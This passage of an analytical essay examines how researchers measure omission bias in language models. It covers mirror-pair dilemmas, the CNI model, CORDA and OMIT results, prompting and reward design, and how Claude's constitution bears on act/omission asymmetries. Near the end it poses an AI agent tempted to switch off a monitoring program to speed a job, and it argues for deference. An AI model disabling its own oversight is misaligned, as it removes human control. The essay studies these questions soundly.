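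| Stop the life-saving drug | Requires acting | From not acting | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.49 |

The respondent has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 probability of following neither consequences nor the norm, and in that case acts with probability 0.4. This adds 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 to the probability of acting in every row. Consequences add 0.30 where they favour acting, and the norm adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 where it requires acting.

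A researcher who knows only the four action rates can work backwards to the parameters:

*C* = 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30

*N* = (0.49 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50

*I* = 1 − 0.14 / [(1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.50)] = 0.60.

The model has only three parameters for four rates, so the rates can fail to fit it. If the model is right, better consequences should raise the action rate by the same amount whether the norm forbids or requires acting. Here the increase is 0.30 in both cases (0.44 − 0.14 and 0.79 − 0.49).

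The two life-saving cases form a mirror pair, with the same outcomes but opposite defaults. If the same influence decides both answers, following the consequences gives (Y,N), with probability 0.30. Following the norm gives (N,Y), with probability 0.35, since the norm counts against the drug whoever is about to give it. The remaining probability is for respondents who follow neither, split into 0.21 for (N,N) and 0.14 for (Y,Y). On this reading of the model, inaction in both cases always comes from a general preference for inaction.

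The model thus has no parameter for someone who accepts the doing/allowing distinction. Suppose a doctor believes that she must not give a lethal drug herself, but need not stop a colleague whose treatment will save more people than it kills. She would still stop a colleague from killing patients to prevent a mild illness. Her action rates, from top to bottom of the table, are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The consequences affect whether she acts only when the norm requires action, which violates the model's prediction.

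The parameters that best fit her answers are *C* = 1/3, *N* = 1/2 and *I* = 1. They imply action rates of 0.33, 0, 0.67 and 0.33, which is a poor fit. A researcher who looked only at the parameters would conclude that this doctor has the strongest possible preference for inaction, even though she always stops the pointless treatment. The four action rates distinguish her from somebody who never acts, who would also get *I* = 1.

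### The dispute over the inaction parameter

In *Consequences, Norms, and Inaction*, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) raise the related objection that Gawronski and colleagues wrongly treat a bias towards harmful omissions as an alternative to deontological judgment, when it is one explanation of why people give deontological answers. Baron regards the bias as a mistake, so he is not defending deontology. But a deontologist can agree with him that refusing to do harm is part of what the *N* parameter should measure.

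Baron and Goodwin also question the cases in which the norm and the consequences agree. Some people reject the option that both are supposed to favour, perhaps because they disagree with the researchers about what the norm requires or which outcome is better.

This is a serious problem for *I*, because its value depends on those answers. In the drug example, 21% of respondents do not stop the pointless treatment, and 14% give it. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives *I* = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.60. If some respondents left the colleague alone because they assumed he knew something they did not, the model would misclassify their trust in him as a preference for inaction.

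In *On the Validity of the CNI Model of Moral Decision-Making* (2020), Gawronski and colleagues reply that the critics confuse behaviour with its explanation. Refusing to sacrifice someone is a behaviour that either respect for a norm or a general reluctance to act can produce. They also dispute Baron and Goodwin's reanalyses of the data. The reply is convincing about a person who will not even stop a pointless lethal treatment, since no norm against harm explains that refusal. It does not help with the doctor who refuses to give the life-saving drug and also refuses to stop it, because the model rests on the assumption that the norm against giving the drug is equally a norm for stopping it.

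An evaluator who uses the CNI dilemmas with language models should also check the answer format. If "yes" always means acting, a habit of saying "no" raises *I* just as a preference for inaction does.

### CNI dilemmas in groups of models

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave the CNI dilemmas to six models. Each model worked alone or in a group of two or three copies of itself, which discussed the case over several rounds. The models rated how acceptable a decision was, from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings between groups and single models, and did not estimate *C*, *N* or *I*.

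On average across models, discussion significantly raised ratings only when both the norm and the consequences favoured acting. Keshmirian and colleagues infer that discussion increased sensitivity to consequences but did not change norm sensitivity or omission bias.

The CNI equations give little support to that inference. If *C* rises from 0.3 to 0.4 in the drug example, the four action rates become 0.52, 0.12, 0.82 and 0.42. The largest changes, of 0.08 and 0.07, occur where norm and consequences conflict. Where both favour acting, the rate rises by only 0.03. No change in the parameters could raise that rate alone, because the equations give better consequences the same effect whether the norm requires acting or forbids it. The result is therefore not good evidence of a change in *C*. It does not refute the model either, because ratings are not action rates and the other changes may have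 been too small to detect.

The results for individual models are harder to interpret, because the paper describes a negative coefficient for QwQ and a positive one for GPT-4.1 as shifts in the same utilitarian direction. In a separate set of dilemmas about acts and omissions, discussion made QwQ and Qwen3 more accepting of harmful acts and GPT-4.1 less accepting of harmful omissions. These comparisons show how discussion changes each kind of judgment, but not whether a model working alone judges acts more harshly than omissions.

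### Keeping the moral facts fixed

An evaluator can avoid the dispute over outcome invariance by making only edits that should not matter on any view, as in Huang's experiment with fixed stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied many such edits to 2,939 personal conflicts and had four models judge who was at fault. They distinguish edits that preserve the dilemma from edits that add a possible reason for a different verdict. Changing the weather or retelling the story in the third person should not change the verdict. If the narrator adds that this isn't the first time they have reacted this way, a model may reasonably blame them more.

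Reversing the default is hard to classify in this scheme because people who disagree about outcome invariance also disagree about whether the reversal can add a reason.

Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Changes in narrative perspective altered 24.3%. To judge whether such figures exceed chance, the researchers also ran each unedited story three times, and the three verdicts were not all the same for 8.3% of the stories. They conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within this noise.

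That comparison is too lenient. The researchers count an edited story as changed if its single verdict differs from the most common of the three original verdicts. Chance produces that result less often than it produces a disagreement among three runs. If there were only two possible verdicts, a three-run disagreement rate of 8.3% would imply that a fourth, unedited run differs from the majority for roughly 2.8% to 5.5% of stories. Surface edits may therefore have a small real effect. The effect of narrative perspective is far too large for chance to explain.

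An evaluator can calculate a similar baseline for a mirror pair. Suppose a model's settled answers are (Y,N), but each answer independently flips 10% of the time. The model will then answer (N,N) in 9% of trials and (Y,Y) in another 9%. This noise doesn't favour inaction, so it cannot explain a large excess of (N,N) over (Y,Y).

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the task and left the story alone. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system prompt (the part of the input that sets up the model's role) changed 22.5%. The largest effect came from giving the models only the story, with no instruction to judge it, which changed 55.0% of verdicts. In that version, 21.0% of responses assigned no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A mirror-pair test that demands "yes" or "no" may likewise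 produce verdicts that a model would not offer in ordinary conversation.

Such tests can rule out some explanations of double inaction, but they cannot detect it, because they never reverse the default. A model could give the same verdict after every rewording and still answer (N,N) to every mirror pair.

### Scoring against a stated order of norms

An evaluator can state a moral standard in the prompt and test whether the model follows it, instead of choosing which standard the model should hold. Such tests are still uncommon. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 75% compared models with a reference standard, 41% assessed consistency, and only 19% tested whether a prompt could steer a model towards a different moral outlook.

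Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas in this way. One version of each prompt lists norms in order of priority and instructs the model to follow them. Another version omits the list, to show what the model does by default. For each norm *i*, the researchers calculate a score *Mᵢ* between 0 and 1 for how well the model's choices satisfy it. The overall score is the weighted average

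*M* = Σ *wᵢMᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is the sum of the weights below it plus 1, divided by a constant *β*. If *β* = 1, three norms have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so no combination of lower norms can outweigh a higher one.

One of the dilemmas is the footbridge case, in which the agent can stop a trolley from killing five people only by pushing a large person in front of it. Suppose the list first forbids direct physical harm to people and then says to minimise the number harmed. If the second norm counts as satisfied only when fewer people die, a model that never pushes scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 0.67, and one that always pushes scores 0.33. If the list contains only the instruction to minimise harm, the model that never pushes scores 0 and the one that always pushes scores 1. The evaluator can therefore score a refusal to push without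 deciding whether consequentialism is true.

Without a list, the choices of nine models scored highest under an order that puts avoiding direct harm first. Singh and colleagues call this a deontological default, but that claim depends on comparing scores across different orders, which they caution against because some orders are easier to satisfy than others. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose choices scored highest under an order based only on minimising harm, yet it had one of the highest rates of double inaction on OMIT. The dilemmas differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a high rate of double inaction as a sign of deontological judgment.

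Comparing individual dilemmas gives better evidence. When saving five people required pulling a lever that would kill one, all ten models chose to pull it in over 90% of runs. When it required pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten favoured inaction in more than half of runs, even when instructed to minimise harm. Both cases require an action that does harm, so neither a general reluctance to act nor the doing/allowing distinction explains the difference. The models seem to respond to something more specific, such as physical contact or using a person as a means. They may also have learned the usual answers to two well-known cases.

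CORDA avoids one weakness of a yes/no test by giving the choice not to push its own label and shuffling the labels between runs, so a preference for one label or position should average out. But the researchers count every refusal to answer as a choice of the default outcome. This matters for gpt-oss-20b, which refused 19.0% of prompts overall and 28.9% of the medical ones. Under the same rule, a model that refused to discuss both frames of a mirror pair would be recorded as choosing inaction twice.

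Every model violated the stated order both with and without the list in some cases, ranging from 14.0% for Mistral Small to 27.4% for Command-R 7B. These figures need some caution because Mistral Small reportedly switched to the correct choice in 60% of cases after receiving the list, yet no model's average score rose by more than 0.05. Both can be true only if the better and worse choices usually have nearly the same score.

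An evaluator could combine this method with a mirror pair. In the trolley case, an instruction to minimise deaths requires (Y,N), and an absolute rule against killing requires (N,N). A model that answers (N,N) under both instructions is not following the first. If the model changes its answers correctly, it can apply either principle, but the test does not show which one it applies when given no rule.

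### Whether stated reasons reveal a principle

Asking a model for its reasons seems a more direct way to find out why it refused twice. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, collected models' reasons in 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. Each response's score was its consequentialist share minus its deontological share, so two consequentialist reasons and one deontological reason would give +0.33.

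When models reasoned before deciding, their reasons were more deontological than when they decided first and explained afterwards, but their decisions shifted toward saving the larger group. The average difference in their reasons fell from 0.230 when they decided first to 0.052 when they reasoned first. On a scale where 0 means always saving the smaller group and 1 means always saving the larger, their average decision rose from 0.641 to 0.792.

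This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the labels do not correspond closely to verdicts. Samway and colleagues class an appeal to the equal value of every life as deontological, but utilitarians also count every life equally, and models that often made this appeal also tended to save the larger group. A "deontological" reason is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse to sacrifice one person for five.

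Researchers would also need to add to the 16 types to study double inaction. The types include saving the vulnerable, obeying the law and choosing at random, but not refusing to kill or refusing to interfere. The dilemmas are only about whom to save, so models had little occasion to give those last two reasons.

Even a clearly stated reason may not be the one that produced the choice. Samway and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models do not always base their answers on the reasoning they write. In one example from CORDA, Command-R 7B had instructions to put human safety above that of robots. Its response gave minimising harm to humans the highest priority, but it then chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, because the robots might rescue people in future.

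Longer reasoning does not guarantee steadier judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models trained to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. When a model's written reasoning showed it re-checking its conclusion in all three task formats, its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when no re-checking appeared. Re-checking is probably more common in harder cases and may not cause the instability, but it does not indicate that a verdict is reliable.

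A model's stated reasons are more useful as predictions of how it will answer new cases. Suppose a model answers (N,N) to the trolley pair. If it explains that killing someone would be wrong, it should be willing to divert the trolley onto an empty track. If it explains that it has no right to interfere, it should refuse there too. The evaluator can present the new case in a separate conversation so that the model cannot simply repeat its earlier explanation.

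### What each design can show about double inaction

The table compares how well each design can distinguish an objection to doing harm from a general reluctance to act, and a choice not to act from a habit of answering "no".

| Design | Objection to doing harm or general reluctance? | Inaction or the word "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror pair alone | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Ratings of matched acts and omissions | Can tell if some of the acts are harmless | Can tell, because there is no yes/no answer |
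| Moral Machine coefficient | Cannot tell, because every choice harms someone | Can tell, if the case labels are balanced |
| CNI dilemmas | Can tell from the four action rates, but not from *I* | Cannot tell if "yes" always means acting |
| Edits that keep the facts fixed | Cannot tell | Can tell if the edits reverse the question |
| Stated order of norms | Can tell whether the model follows either principle on request | Can tell, because inaction has its own label |
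| Stated reasons | Suggest an answer to test on new cases | Can tell if the model states its choice in full |

Adding one CNI case to a mirror pair would help. In the drug example, the pair asks whether to give the life-saving drug and whether to stop a colleague from giving it. The extra case asks whether to stop a colleague from giving a lethal drug for a mild illness. A model that answers "no" to the pair but "yes" to the extra case is not simply unwilling to act, and it does not always say "no". If it also answers "no" to the extra case, an objection to doing harm cannot explain that answer, since stopping the colleague would harm nobody.

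## Prompting or training a model to be outcome-consistent

A developer who regards double inaction as a fault can try to reduce it by changing the prompt or training the model further. The consistency score then becomes a target. If the developer rewards outcome-consistent answers, the model learns outcome invariance, whether or not anyone chose it as a moral view.

### What the reward teaches

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for (Y,N) or (N,Y) and 0 for (N,N) or (Y,Y). A respondent with weights *kA* and *kB* against intervening answers (N,N), and so scores 0, whenever the gain *D* lies between −*kB* and *kA*. If the training items cover many values of *D*, she can earn the reward on every item only if *kA* + *kB* = 0. Training therefore pushes the sum towards zero, whether the weights come from an objection to killing or from a general reluctance to act, because the reward depends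 only on the answers.

The reward also doesn't favour the better outcome, since (N,Y) and (Y,N) receive the same score. Penalising only double inaction would be even worse, because a model could then get a perfect score by always answering "yes".

The developer could instead choose a narrower target, rewarding the model for diverting the trolley onto an empty track and leaving the ordinary trolley pair out of training. A general reluctance to act would then lower the model's reward, but an objection to killing would not. The developer could also keep training items such as the debt to a relative, where the doing/allowing distinction gives little support to double inaction. But someone has to decide which items to include, and for many of them that is a moral decision.

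### Four prompts and their effects

Lee and colleagues trained no models but tested four prompts on the eight models in their main experiment. In the first, they told the model to think step by step before answering. In the second, they asked it to state a moral principle in one sentence, without using "yes", "no" or any specific action verb from the question, and then apply it. In the third, they asked for a tentative answer, the best case for the opposite answer, and a final answer. In the fourth, they asked the model to give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and then give a final answer to the original question. They still presented each frame in a separate call.

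| Prompt | Double inaction | Double action | Outcome-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a principle first | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Argue for the opposite | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Imagine the mirror case | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Averaged over the eight models, step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate of double inaction by 0.160 but raised the rate of double action by 0.081, so only about half of the reduction became a gain in outcome-consistency. Llama-3.1-70B became less outcome-consistent when it stated a principle first (0.792, down from 0.844). Its rate of double inaction fell from 0.110 to 0.014, but its rate of double action rose from 0.046 to 0.194. A developer who looked only at the omission bias rate would have seen a near-perfect result.

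One small model distorts the average for the principle prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of double inaction rose from 0.491 to 0.896 under that prompt, while the other seven models averaged 0.109, almost the same as their 0.106 with step-by-step reasoning. The answer format may be partly responsible. The principle prompt and the mirror-case prompt show the final answer as one line with "yes" and "no" separated by a bar, while the other prompts show two separate answer lines. Llama-3.1-8B answered (N,N) in 90% and 96% of pairs under the two single-line prompts, and in 38% to 49% under the others. The other models don't show this pattern, and the prompts differ in other ways, but Lee and colleagues could test the explanation by using the same answer format in every prompt.

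They attribute the results to when the model commits to an answer. The two prompts that raised double inaction both ask for a tentative answer at the start, and a model that starts by choosing inaction may then rationalise that choice. This is plausible, but to confirm it, an evaluator would need to move the tentative answer to a later step.

The wording of the mirror-case prompt could also matter. It instructs the model to judge the reversed case "on its own merits" and not to carry over its first conclusion, so the two verdicts don't have to agree. The prompt draws attention to the default, which someone who accepts the doing/allowing distinction has reason to consider. But Gemini-2.0-flash's rate of double inaction rose from 0.063 to 0.683 under this prompt, and it is hard to believe that one extra step revealed a principle the model had almost never applied before.

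### Removing a bias or choosing a principle?

Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when the model forms a moral view before it commits to an answer. To examine this, they took the 517 cases where a model had originally answered (N,N) and they had a step-by-step response, and searched those responses for moral principles.

| Answer pair after reasoning | Cases | Named a moral theory or principle | Used any principle-like language |
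|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-consistent | 270 | 38.1% | 60.7% |
| Still double inaction | 174 | 29.9% | 44.8% |
| Double action | 73 | 43.8% | 61.6% |

Responses that mentioned principles were more likely to move away from double inaction, but principles appeared just as often in the cases that moved to double action as in those that moved to an outcome-consistent pair.

The rates also imply that the models gave 246 double-action pairs after reasoning, compared with 106 before. Since only 73 came from double inaction, at least 50 must have come from pairs that the models had answered outcome-consistently before reasoning. Some of these changes may be chance variation between runs, but reasoning made some answers less consistent and others more so.

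A principle about outcomes leads to outcome-consistent answers, but a principle about the agent's own conduct may not. A driver who applies "The animal's suffering should end quickly" will tell the friend to euthanize the deer in one frame and let him proceed in the other. "I should not order a death" rules out giving the order but doesn't address whether to stop the friend, so a driver who applies it may answer "no" both times.

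The principle prompt may favour principles about outcomes. It requires a position on "the substantive situation" and bars the question's action verbs, which makes it harder to distinguish ordering something from failing to stop it. Lee and colleagues meant the restriction to keep the model from committing to the literal question too early. The restriction doesn't exclude every rule about conduct, since the principle that killing is wrong can be stated without the verb "divert". Evaluators could sort the stated principles into those about outcomes and those about conduct to see how much the restriction matters.

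The example response in Lee and colleagues' paper doesn't settle the matter. Llama-3.1-70B first answered (N,N) to the case of the doctor whose colleague illegally gives medicine to the poor. After reasoning step by step, it chose not to report him in the action frame and to withdraw the report in the omission frame. It cited doing no harm in both frames, but its main reason for withdrawing the report was the benefit to patients. A deontologist could reach the same answers if the doctor had prepared the report herself.

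The trolley pair would be a better test. If a model states that it is wrong to kill one person to save others and then answers (Y,N), it has become outcome-consistent by abandoning its own principle. If it answers (N,N), it has applied the principle correctly, but the benchmark counts the prompt as having failed.

### What chatbot training adds

Prompts change how a model answers on one occasion, but the preference for inaction may come from training. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned as a general chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no", while the pretrained model and Centaur did not. Centaur had also been fine-tuned, so the cause seems to be something specific to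 chatbot training.

The paper's abstract, reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2025), claims only "some evidence" that fine-tuning induces the biases, which is appropriately cautious for a comparison within one model family. The absence of a bias in the other two versions is also hard to interpret. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would give (N,N) and (Y,Y) equally often, so it would seem unbiased too. If Centaur imitates people well, it should show some preference for inaction, because people do.

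The Decoder reports on a larger comparison, using about 26 million responses, in which pretrained models from three families predicted people's behaviour in experiments better than their fine-tuned counterparts did. This is indirect support, because it suggests that fine-tuning moves models away from human answers in general but does not show that it moves them towards inaction.

Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, calls the result paradoxical because the biases came from efforts to make the model behave in ways that the company and its users considered good. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". The warning is fair for the tendency to say "no", which nobody would endorse on reflection. Whether it is fair for the bias toward inaction depends on whether the people who rated the responses were making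 a mistake. If they preferred cautious advice because they thought a chatbot should be slow to recommend harming someone, the training may have taught the model their view and extended it to cases where nobody would be harmed.

Maier recommends testing systematically for inconsistent responses instead of relying on people's ratings. Such tests would expose the tendency to say "no", but a test built from mirror pairs would replace the raters' moral assumptions with another moral assumption, outcome invariance.

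### More consistent without better judgment

A model can also become more consistent without judging any better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas. They took the dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that, in each one, the agent could fulfil either of two duties but not both. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical perspective. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders and received a reward for writing the ones it preferred. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

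They then tested the model on dilemmas it had not seen, including the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios from which Lee and colleagues built OMIT. Reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. This test measured the effect of option order, not of the difference between acts and omissions. No moral theory makes the order relevant, so the change is an improvement on any view.

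| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options switch places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the reference moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The second row, which the researchers call moral sycophancy, is also a kind of inconsistency. When two people in a conflict each give their account, a sycophantic model sides with both. Training halved the effect of option order but left moral sycophancy almost unchanged, so it did not make the model consistent in general. The model also became less consistent as a judge of human-written arguments, reversing its preference with the order of presentation in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

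The model's tone changed most, becoming more confident. It used more words such as "must" and "should", and its indirect replies to people asking for advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. It also became slightly more likely to accept a false premise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is often the one the user supplied.

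Examples in the prompt had different effects. With four examples chosen to show the desired behaviour, the untrained model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the options were reordered, and its moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. Four arbitrary examples also reduced the order effect, to 4.3%, without reducing sycophancy. Consistency under reordering therefore seems easy to produce, and is little evidence of what else has changed.

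The researchers trained only one small model, ran each version of the training once, and scored each fable against a single reference moral that readers might dispute. They also rewarded the quality of arguments, not consistency, so the greater consistency was a side effect. Despite these limits, a developer who trained on mirror pairs should expect the same gap between consistency and good judgment, and would also face the problem that a change in the default may matter morally.

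### Which biases should developers remove?

*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) argues that removing cognitive biases does not make a model neutral. In its example, a self-driving car is about to hit three pedestrians and could turn left and hit one. A car biased towards inaction stays on course, which is not a neutral choice. But to correct the bias, a developer has to decide what the car should do instead, and that decision isn't neutral either.

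They contrast this with social stereotypes, which most researchers agree should be reduced. Cognitive biases are often useful shortcuts, and whether one works well depends on the situation. A developer could keep the useful ones and remove the rest, but to tell which are useful, she must first decide which results are desirable.

Dentella and colleagues also apply the argument to the tendency to answer "no", but it is weaker there. If a model says that it neither approves nor opposes diverting the trolley, a developer can require it to give compatible answers without taking sides between moral theories. She takes a side only if she also decides which answer it should give. With double inaction, she takes a side just by requiring consistency, because some theories permit a verdict to change with the default.

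A developer who keeps a preference for inaction that chatbot training introduced has also made a moral choice, as the example of the car shows, so the objection is not a reason to leave models as they are. Whether she keeps the preference or changes it, she can say which standard she is applying and why.

An alternative standard is consistency within a stated moral theory. In *Incoherent by Design*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three models to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist about closely related versions of a case. They used Gemini and human annotators to translate the responses into logical statements, then looked for contradictions among responses given under the same theory. Contradiction rates reached 78% for some combinations of theory and scenario. Some contradictions may reflect real differences between the versions, which raised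 slightly different moral tensions.

A reward based on this standard would not have to penalise a deontologist for double inaction, but whether it did would depend on how the model's statements were translated into logic. Suppose a model says that it is forbidden to turn the trolley onto the one person, and forbidden to turn it onto the five. The agent can obey both rules by leaving the switch alone. If a translator turned these rules about conduct into rules about outcomes, writing that it is forbidden for the one to die and forbidden for the five to die, no choice would satisfy both, and the model would seem to contradict itself.

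### When the developer asks for an asymmetry

Some developers publish texts that describe how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for its model Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the document during training to criticise and revise its own responses. If the text treats acts and omissions differently, that difference can therefore affect the model's behaviour.

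Several instructions in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) limit what Claude itself may do. Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful while "avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It also sets "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours in which Claude "should never engage", including, Fortune reports, giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. A rule against helping with an attack differs from a goal of minimising attacks. Claude can always obey the rule by declining to help, but pursuing the goal could require it to intervene against other people, or even to help with a small attack to prevent a larger one.

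A mirror pair shows the difference. Suppose a group will carry out a large attack unless it gets help with a much smaller one. In the action frame, the model can provide the help. In the omission frame, someone else is about to provide it, and the model can stop them, but then the large attack goes ahead. A model that follows the constraint must answer "no" in the action frame, whatever the consequences. In the omission frame, the constraint doesn't require it to intervene, and the threat of the larger attack is a strong reason not to. It therefore answers "no" in both frames (N,N), which Lee and colleagues would score as omission bias.

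Without the threat of a larger attack, the model should refuse to help and should also stop the other person if it has the authority and can do so safely, which gives (N,Y).

Instructions about human oversight can produce double inaction in much more ordinary cases. Lawfare quotes the constitution's first core value as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee the dispositions and actions of AI". Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers, and a program that monitors the agent is slowing down an urgent job. In the action frame, the agent can switch the monitoring off. In the omission frame, the responsible administrator has scheduled the monitoring to go off overnight, and the agent can cancel that. In both frames, the agent's choice determines whether the monitoring stays on. Respect for oversight should lead the agent to answer "no" both times, leaving the monitoring on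 in the first frame and letting the administrator's decision stand in the second, though it might tell her about any concerns.

OMIT leaves superiors out of its scenarios to avoid this kind of deference. That makes sense for a test that casts the model as a person making a private moral choice. But a developer may want an AI agent under human supervision to defer, and a benchmark that counted this deference as omission bias would penalise the agent for following its instructions.

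A text can also separate acts from omissions by ranking duties. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* mentions that the constitution lists "strong" and weak duties. Suppose a developer gives its model a strong duty not to deceive people and a weaker duty to volunteer information. A company using the model tells it not to discuss rivals, and a customer wrongly believes that a rival's product is unsafe. The model should not plant that belief, but the company's instruction might outweigh the weaker duty to correct it. If it does, the model would answer (N,N) to a mirror pair where "yes" means planting the belief in one frame and correcting it in the other.

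A developer who trained a model on such a text and also rewarded outcome-consistency would be training it toward conflicting answers. She could avoid this by scoring the cases the text covers against the text and leaving them out of the consistency reward. Double inaction would still be a fault in some other cases. For example, a rule against helping with weapons or undermining oversight gives a model no reason to advise against a worthwhile medical operation just because it hasn't been booked.
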